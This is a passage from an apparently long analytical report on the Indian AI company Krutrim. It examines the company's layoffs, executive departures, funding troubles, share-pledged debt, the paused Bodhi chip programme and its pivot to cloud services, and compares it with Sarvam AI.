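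The team that remained in May 2026 was small and had little to do with language models. None of Aggarwal's three deputies had a title in AI research. Navendu Agarwal had been Ola's chief information officer when he announced the 700-billion-parameter model that never appeared. Barathalwar, a chip designer and the other founder of Bodhi Computing, became the senior technologist, although Krutrim had paused work on its chips. HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026), published at the end of July, mentions no change among the deputies.

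### Layoffs and headcount

Krutrim cut jobs three times in the summer of 2025. It dismissed more than a dozen people in June and more than 100 in July, according to Inc42's *Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees In Fresh Job Cuts*. The July cuts fell mainly on the linguistics team, which transcribes, labels and checks language data for training models. Vishwakarma reported in *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim lays off 100 employees* that Krutrim had hired them only about six months earlier to train and evaluate its assistant in at least ten Indian languages.

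In early September the company cut about 50 more linguistics jobs, including those of team leads and transcribers for Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi. Some senior members of the text-to-speech team also lost their jobs, according to People Matters' *Ola’s AI venture Krutrim faces turbulence with fresh 50 layoffs*.

HRKatha describes two further rounds of layoffs in 2026. One reduced the sales and business operations teams, and the other, in July, removed 20 to 25 people from product and engineering. Krutrim did not confirm the July number and said it periodically reviews its structure as it grows. Sil, writing in May, described recent layoffs in AI research, linguistics and chip design. Either Krutrim made more than two rounds of cuts in 2026, or some of those layoffs happened late in 2025.

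Published totals for Krutrim's 2025 layoffs conflict. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs* put them at nearly 200 by September, and Bhushan put them at more than 200, but the three rounds add up to only about 165. Sharma and People Matters also report more than 200, but they include resignations, and the total probably does include them.

The counts of senior exits have a similar problem. Outlook Business wrote in January 2026 that about a dozen of Aggarwal's lieutenants had left, while others cite "over 20" exits in the financial year to March 2025 alone. Entrackr's *Ola’s Krutrim cuts 50 jobs in linguistics team* specifies that those exits were "across levels", which matches SightsIn Plus's count of at least half a dozen leaders and over a dozen other employees. Outlook Business's figure looks low if directors count as lieutenants, since 17 of the people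 in the table had left by January 2026.

The reported size of the linguistics team is harder to reconcile with that of the company. Sharma put the team at around 600 before the layoffs and about 400 after the September round. Sil's sources put the whole company at more than 550 in August. The figures are compatible, because the 600 dates from before the July cuts, but they leave only 100 or so people in August to run a cloud, design chips and build models and apps, which seems too few. The linguistics figure may include contract workers who were not on Krutrim's payroll.

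Even with that doubt, linguists probably made up most of Krutrim's workforce in mid-2025. Sil's sources put headcount at 150 to 160 in March 2026, a fall of more than 70% in seven months. If all 400 linguists who remained after September's cut had also left, Krutrim would have had only about 100 people, fewer than it had in March. Much of the fall may therefore reflect the end of annotation work rather than engineers quitting. That can't explain the whole fall, since most of the chip team left in the same period.

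The reported layoffs account for little of the drop in headcount. September's cut of 50 is the only one between August and March with a published number, which leaves roughly 350 departures unexplained. A cut of 20 to 25 people in July 2026 would be between an eighth and a sixth of the March workforce. It would be nearly half the staff only if Krutrim had shrunk to about 50 people by then, which HRKatha does not report.

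### Working at Krutrim

Former employees described the turnover to Outlook Business. One said that within days of joining they were the "oldest person in the team", because everyone else had quit or lost their jobs. In a group of 30 engineers, perhaps 15 would be active, while the others looked for work or served out their notice.

Few people knew where to find the company's APIs or who was responsible for them. Engineers asked around on Slack, sometimes messaging people who had left weeks before. Getting access, which should have taken ten minutes, could take nearly a month. There were no regular team meetings to sort out such problems, and new teams sometimes redid work that earlier ones had finished. Departures under these conditions tend to cause more departures, because each one makes the work harder for whoever is left. The departures may also help explain the poor documentation that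 customers complained about.

Aggarwal dismissed work-life balance as "a Western cultural import" and argued for a 70-hour week, according to Longreads' *Death of an Indian Tech Worker* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the magazine Rest of World.

A young machine-learning engineer at Krutrim died in May 2025, and police treated the case as an "unnatural death", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Young Techie at Ola's Krutrim Found Dead in Bengaluru Lake*. An anonymous post, said to be by a colleague, alleged that his manager had put him under intense pressure and that he had taken on an overwhelming workload after two teammates resigned. Rediff reported a former employee's allegation that staff were routinely verbally abused. Krutrim said it was deeply saddened and that he had been on personal leave when he died, and it pledged its support.

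### Changing priorities

One of Sil's sources said Aggarwal "never focused on one thing at a time" and confused the team by repeatedly changing direction. The best-documented change came in early 2025, when he wanted a product like Perplexity. A former executive told Outlook Business that this was so disruptive because such a search assistant mostly needs engineers who can connect existing open models, whereas Krutrim was organised to train models and had a large data-science and research staff.

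This could well explain why people who worked on models and data left later in 2025. It can't explain why executives left in 2024, before Aggarwal took an interest in Perplexity. It also isn't an obvious reason for a cloud architect or a finance director to leave, since their work would have changed much less.

The complaint is more convincing as a description of how Aggarwal worked throughout. In July 2024 he had already pushed the team to turn its chatbot into a full assistant, and his staff say he then lost interest. The hiring dates also support the complaint. The linguists Krutrim dismissed in July 2025 must have joined around the start of that year, just as Aggarwal was turning to a product that needed them less.

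### Deadlines

A senior executive in the cloud business told Outlook Business that he left because of unrealistic deadlines. Amazon's cloud had taken "about 25 years" to reach its current standard, he said, and Aggarwal wanted similar functionality in six months. "That was my cue to leave." (Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006, so 20 years is closer, but this hardly affects his point.)

This is among the better pieces of evidence because the executive was explaining his own decision rather than guessing at other people's, but it is only one man's reason. Pressure of this kind could have driven people out at any time after Krutrim opened its cloud in May 2024, so the departure dates neither support nor undermine the explanation. It does fit how Aggarwal had worked before. Another senior Krutrim executive told the magazine that Aggarwal's ability to raise resources and expand quickly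 suited ride-hailing, whereas an AI company has to choose a niche and improve its product for years, or else compete directly with Google and OpenAI.

### Money

Krutrim promised its senior recruits that money would not be a problem, according to Outlook Business, but by early 2025 they had begun to worry about cash. Those worries came too late to explain the departures of 2024, when the company had recently raised $50 million. They explain the chip team's exits much better, because chip design costs a great deal for years before it earns anything, and Mathew reported those exits in the same months that Krutrim was struggling to raise funds.

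The lack of funding and the departures may each have worsened the other, though. Engineers leave when a company can't pay for their project, and their leaving makes investors hesitate.

### Short tenures across the Ola group

Senior executives had also been leaving Aggarwal's other companies quickly. Hemant Bakshi left as chief executive of Ola Cabs within three months of his appointment in 2024, and its chief financial officer, Karthik Gupta, stepped down that May, according to Business Standard. Outlook Business describes several other executives who quit group companies within months.

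This pattern includes the 2024 departures that the turn to Perplexity and the shortage of cash don't explain. It points to Aggarwal, whom these companies have in common, but doesn't show what he did to cause it. *Ola's triple-unicorn ride runs into speed bumps* (Narayanan V, 2026) suggests that he was trying to do too much, and that running a scooter manufacturer, a ride-hailing platform and an AI company at once strained the group's management. Kashyap Kompella, a technology analyst, made much the same point to Outlook Business and recommended bringing in experienced leaders with real authority.

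Some facts suggest that Aggarwal himself was not the only reason people left. Jain worked in the group for about three years, Sunit S came back, and Barathalwar stayed on after his co-founder left. SightsIn Plus reported that some people had better offers or personal reasons, and Kumar went on to a senior AI post at the Tata Group. But strong demand for AI specialists would have affected Krutrim's Indian competitors too, and Sil reports that Sarvam and Gnani.ai expanded their teams while Krutrim's shrank.

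### The company's account

Krutrim's spokesperson said the September 2025 layoffs came because the "current phase" of data annotation was complete, and described them as part of a move to leaner teams. This is plausible as at least a partial explanation, because annotation is project work and few companies need hundreds of annotators permanently.

There are some reasons to doubt this explanation. Krutrim was still developing Krutrim-3, which would presumably have needed more language data. People Matters reported that insiders expected the company to outsource some of the language work, so perhaps the work hadn't ended and Krutrim only wanted it done more cheaply. The explanation also doesn't account for the departures of the executives, most of whom had nothing to do with annotation.

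Jain, Shah, Bhargava and the others who left before Krutrim's first layoffs probably did not leave as part of a plan to shrink the company, because it was still trying to grow. In spring 2025, about two months before those layoffs, it was advertising for AI researchers, speech scientists and cloud engineers in Bengaluru, California and Singapore. Its spokesperson told Inc42 that there was "a lot of interest amongst top talent globally".

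## Why did Krutrim stop building models and chips and turn to cloud services?

Krutrim ran short of money in 2025 while trying to build language models, chips, consumer apps and a cloud service all at once. The cloud service was the easiest to keep going because the Ola companies were already paying to use it. Late that year, Krutrim paused its chip work and moved its money and staff to the cloud service.

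### Money promised and money raised

In February 2025 Aggarwal announced that he was investing ₹2,000 crore (about $230 million) in Krutrim and pledged to raise this to ₹10,000 crore by the following year, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees Amid Slow Traction*. The ₹2,000 crore reportedly came from his family office. In a longer account in early 2026, Outlook Business described the announcement as an attempt to calm staff who had heard that cash was short, and said the ₹10,000 crore had not yet arrived.

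It isn't clear how much of the ₹2,000 crore (about $230 million) reached Krutrim. Sil cites media reports that the company was burning $4 million to $5 million in cash a month. At that rate, the full amount would have lasted about four years, but Krutrim was short of money within months. Either much of the investment did not arrive, or the company quickly spent it on data centres and processors.

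Outside investors were not covering the gap. Krutrim cut its fundraising target from $500 million to $300 million because interest was weak, Outlook Business reported, citing the Economic Times. In November 2025 Mathew reported that the fundraising was still delayed. By January 2026 Krutrim had raised no reported outside equity since a $50 million round two years earlier, which would have covered 10 to 12 months of spending at the reported rate. Industry insiders told Outlook Business that investors held back because none of Krutrim's products had taken off, while some AI start-ups were going from nothing to $100 million in revenue within a year.

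### The Ola Electric shares behind Krutrim's debt

Aggarwal borrowed against his own shares instead. In November 2024 he promised a group of lenders not to sell 4.83 crore (48.3 million) of his Ola Electric shares, as security for Krutrim's debt, according to Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal Pledges Ola Electric Stake To Raise Debt For Krutrim*. In February 2025 he added another 5.88 crore. Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal Pledges Additional 5.88 Cr Ola Electric Shares For Krutrim Debt* valued the combined holding at ₹604 crore.

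Ola Electric's stock-exchange filing *General Update Regarding Creation of Pledge on Promoter Shares* (2025) lists the company Krutrim Data Centre as the borrower, and credit funds run by the Indian finance firms Avendus and InCred among the lenders. In September 2025, after a lock-in on some of his shares expired, Aggarwal replaced his promise with a full pledge over the same shares, which made up 2.43% of Ola Electric.

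Pledging shares lets a founder raise money without selling them, but he can lose them. A borrower who cannot repay on time typically has to hand the pledged shares to the lender (Kartik, 2025, *Aggarwal pledges 2% of Ola Electric for group firm's loan*). If the share price falls, the shares cover less of the loan, and the lender can ask for more security. If the founder has none, the lender may sell the shares, which pushes the price down further for all shareholders.

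Some of this pressure fell on Aggarwal. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal Pays ₹20cr Collateral to Prop Up Pledged Ola Electric Shares* reports that he had raised ₹250 crore for Krutrim Data Centre at interest rates of 14.9% to 15.9%. As weak scooter sales drove down Ola Electric's share price, he added about ₹20 crore in cash as extra security, which the article describes as voluntary. By 16 December 2025 the shares had fallen to ₹34.50, so the pledged 2.43% stake was worth about ₹370 crore, nearly 40% less than in March.

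That week he sold Ola Electric shares for about ₹324 crore, according to Angel One's *Ola Electric Shares in Focus on Dec 22* (2025). Ola Electric's *Company Statement Dated December 18, 2025* (2025) confirmed that he used the money to repay a loan of about ₹260 crore and free all his pledged shares, by then 3.93% of the company. The statement did not name Krutrim, and some of the debt may have belonged to another business, since Kartik had found a third pledge for a loan from Aditya Birla Capital to a group company that Ola Electric did not identify. But the September filing links 2.43 of the 3.93 percentage points to Krutrim, and The Free Press Journal's *Ola Electric Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Sells Shares* (2025) also linked the borrowing to it.

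Aggarwal therefore seems to have cleared Krutrim's debt by selling his own shares, at about the time Krutrim was narrowing its business to cloud services. In autumn 2026 he pledged 4.32% of Ola Electric to buy new shares in that company. According to the broker Zerodha, he had no other pledges or similar restrictions on his shares then, so they no longer backed any borrowing by Krutrim.

### The Bodhi chips

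Aggarwal announced three families of chips at Ola's annual event in August 2024. Bodhi would run large AI models, Sarv would do general computing, and Ojas would work in devices outside the data centre, according to DatacenterDynamics' *India's Krutrim plans three chips and 1GW cloud expansion from 2026*. The first Bodhi chip was due in 2026, later than the end-of-2025 production date he gave when he launched Krutrim. Bodhi 2 was to follow in 2028 and handle models with 10 trillion parameters, about 800 times as many as Krutrim-2. The plan also included data centres that would use a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

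Besides the designers it had gained with Bodhi Computing, Krutrim had two foreign partners, Arm and Untether AI. Arm is a British company that licenses its processor designs to many chipmakers. Untether AI was a Canadian start-up whose chips do calculations right beside the memory that holds the data. Running a language model requires repeatedly fetching billions of parameters from memory, so moving them a shorter distance saves a lot of energy.

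At the event, the partners demonstrated an Untether card alongside an Arm-based processor, a combination that Untether AI (2024) said was faster and much cheaper than existing systems built on graphics processors. It described the joint work as developing "Untether AI's next generation datacenter solutions". The demonstration was evidence that Untether had a working chip, but it gave little indication of how close Krutrim was to having one. Untether closed in June 2025, and the American chipmaker AMD hired many of its engineers.

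Krutrim's own chip designers began leaving in September. Outlook Business reported that the Bodhi schedule had slipped by January 2026 because much of the team had left. Krutrim later described the halt as a "pause" and part of a realignment in late 2025, but Sil wrote that the chip division had been effectively "dismantled". Krutrim kept a few chip specialists in senior posts, so it could try again, but it would have to rebuild most of the team first.

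### The cloud company

An AI cloud business buys graphics processors (GPUs), houses them in data centres and rents them out. It can charge customers as soon as the machines are running, long before a new chip would bring in revenue. Krutrim had been selling cloud services since 2024, so its change of strategy mainly meant dropping everything else.

In a statement on 5 May 2026, Krutrim (2026) reported revenue of about ₹300 crore for FY26 (the year to 31 March), three times the previous year's figure. It also reported its first annual net profit, with a margin of more than 10%, which implies a profit of at least about ₹30 crore. It said it had over 25 large enterprise customers, including telecoms companies and banks, and had committed most of its GPU capacity to customers outside the Ola group. It described itself as self-funded, with no immediate need for money from investors or its founder.

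Krutrim said it had built its cloud "without external dependencies", but this can be true only of the software, because without Bodhi it has to use processors that other companies design. It did not say whether its accounts had been audited or whether they covered Krutrim Data Centre, the company that had borrowed against Aggarwal's shares. A year's interest on ₹250 crore at the reported rates would be ₹37 crore to ₹40 crore, more than the smallest profit consistent with Krutrim's figures. "Self-funded" also seems overstated, because Aggarwal repaid that company's debt.

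The profit is surprising. A cash burn of $4 million to $5 million a month is roughly ₹400 crore to ₹500 crore a year, and Krutrim still had hundreds of linguists and a chip team when FY26 began. Extra revenue of about ₹200 crore would not cover that. Lower costs could account for some of the difference, since the company shrank sharply during the year. Accounting could explain more, because a company pays for its GPUs at once but records their cost over several years. The profit is therefore possible, but it would take audited accounts to show where it came from.

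Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thought the move made commercial sense but wanted to see the claims tested. "The standard of proof must rise with the claim," he told TechCrunch. Krutrim did not answer TechCrunch's questions about its revenue mix or customers. The TechCrunch report appears in AIChief's *India's first GenAI unicorn shifts to cloud services*.

### How much of the revenue came from outside Ola?

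In FY25 Krutrim had revenue of ₹101.7 crore, and almost 90% of it came from Ola companies, according to Sil. Only about ₹10 crore came from everyone else. Krutrim has not disclosed the split for FY26.

| Share of FY26 revenue from outside Ola | Outside revenue | Multiple of FY25 outside revenue | Revenue from Ola companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ₹30 crore | 3 | ₹270 crore |
| 37% | ₹111 crore | 11 | ₹189 crore |
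| 50% | ₹150 crore | 15 | ₹150 crore |
| 70% | ₹210 crore | 21 | ₹90 crore |

If outside customers provided at least 37% of Krutrim's revenue, they would account for more than half of the year's growth, which would be good evidence of real demand. A share above 50% would be strong evidence, because most of Krutrim's revenue would then come from customers who could easily have gone elsewhere. At 10%, the threefold growth would mostly be Aggarwal's companies buying more from each other.

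There is some reason to think the share did rise, since Ola's businesses were shrinking and it would be odd for their cloud bill to triple. Ola Cabs' revenue fell about 42% in FY25, to ₹1,170.9 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Ola Cabs Loss Widens To ₹662.4 Crore In FY25*. Figures published by Citigroup show Ola Electric's revenue halved the following year, from ₹4,514 crore to ₹2,253 crore. Even so, the group could have moved more of its computing to Krutrim or paid it higher prices.

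Outlook Business reported in January 2026 that Krutrim's cloud had no significant external customers, and the financial year (FY26) ended less than three months later. Krutrim's statement that most of its GPU capacity was committed to outside customers could still be true, since it described the position in May. Contracts signed that spring would bring in most of their revenue after FY26. Outside customers therefore probably accounted for more than 10% of the year's revenue, but a majority seems unlikely.

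Krutrim will also have to keep those customers. A founder who had used its cloud told Sil that the company was "too ambitious before they had enough depth in their product". The founder saw little reason to choose Krutrim over Amazon, Microsoft or Google except to save money early on. Krutrim also competes with Indian companies such as Neysa, an AI cloud company in Mumbai. Neysa raised $600 million in February 2026 in a round led by the American investment firm Blackstone, according to Sacra's *Neysa*. Z47, the investor that made Krutrim a unicorn, had invested in Neysa in October 2024.

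### The cost of AI in India

Krutrim may have turned to cloud services because no Indian start-up could have afforded what Aggarwal planned. Leading American AI companies raise billions of dollars. Indian start-ups building AI for Indian languages had raised a total of $399 million in 2026 by late October, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). Chips are harder still, because they are expensive to develop and India has little of the industry needed to make them. Gogia thought that infrastructure might be the more viable business in India for now.

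Sarvam AI is the best test of this explanation, because it started around the same time with similar funding. Founded in mid-2023, it raised $41 million that December, a month before Krutrim announced its $50 million. Sarvam went on to train models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch. In June 2026 it raised $234 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026). The Indian IT company HCLTech supplied about $150 million of that and planned to develop models with Sarvam for its own clients worldwide, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026).

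Investors backed Sarvam even though its FY26 revenue was only ₹45.1 crore, less than a sixth of what Krutrim reported. They were willing to fund Indian language models that had barely begun to earn money, as Krutrim had been asking them to do since early 2025, so cost alone can't explain why they turned Krutrim down.

The argument about cost still has some merit. Das reports that Sarvam took $345 million of that $399 million, which left $54 million for all its competitors. India may have had enough private money for one large developer of language models but not for two. Sarvam also has not shown that its models can earn back their costs. In July 2026 it announced plans for a model with 1 trillion parameters (Ghosh, 2026, *Made In India AI Sarvam To Build 1-Trillion-Parameter Model*), which will be expensive. It later hired a former head of Google Cloud in India to run its business side,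 and Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) judged that building a sustainable business would be its bigger test.

### Government help

Sarvam also received subsidised computing from the Indian government to train its models, which Krutrim did not. The government chose 12 organisations for the subsidy under its IndiaAI Mission, including Sarvam and Gnani.ai. Computing is one of the largest costs of training a model, so the subsidy let Sarvam do much more with its first $41 million, and the models it trained presumably helped it raise the next $234 million.

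How far the lack of a subsidy excuses Krutrim depends on whether it applied for one. If the government turned it down, Krutrim had no choice but to compete with a subsidised rival. If it never applied, going without was another of Aggarwal's decisions, and perhaps a reasonable one, since Krutrim already had its own cloud. Either way, the subsidy was for models, so it would not have paid for Bodhi, the assistant or the maps.

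### Krutrim's own choices

Sil argues that Krutrim took on too much by starting several businesses that each needed a lot of capital, specialist staff and years of work. Companies that do many things at once don't always fail, and Sarvam also says it is building the full stack. But Sarvam's models and infrastructure largely serve the same customers, mainly businesses and governments. Krutrim was also designing processors, mapping roads and trying to win consumers from ChatGPT, which required different skills and meant selling to different buyers.

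Cost is a good explanation for the end of the chip programme, which would have strained any company of Krutrim's size. It explains the pause in model-building less well, since Sarvam kept building models, though with government help. Krutrim-2 was good enough in Indian languages to build on, but Krutrim had to fund its successor from the same money as chips that would earn nothing for years. Aggarwal could have delayed the chips until the models or the cloud business covered their costs, but he announced three chip families seven months after raising $50 million.
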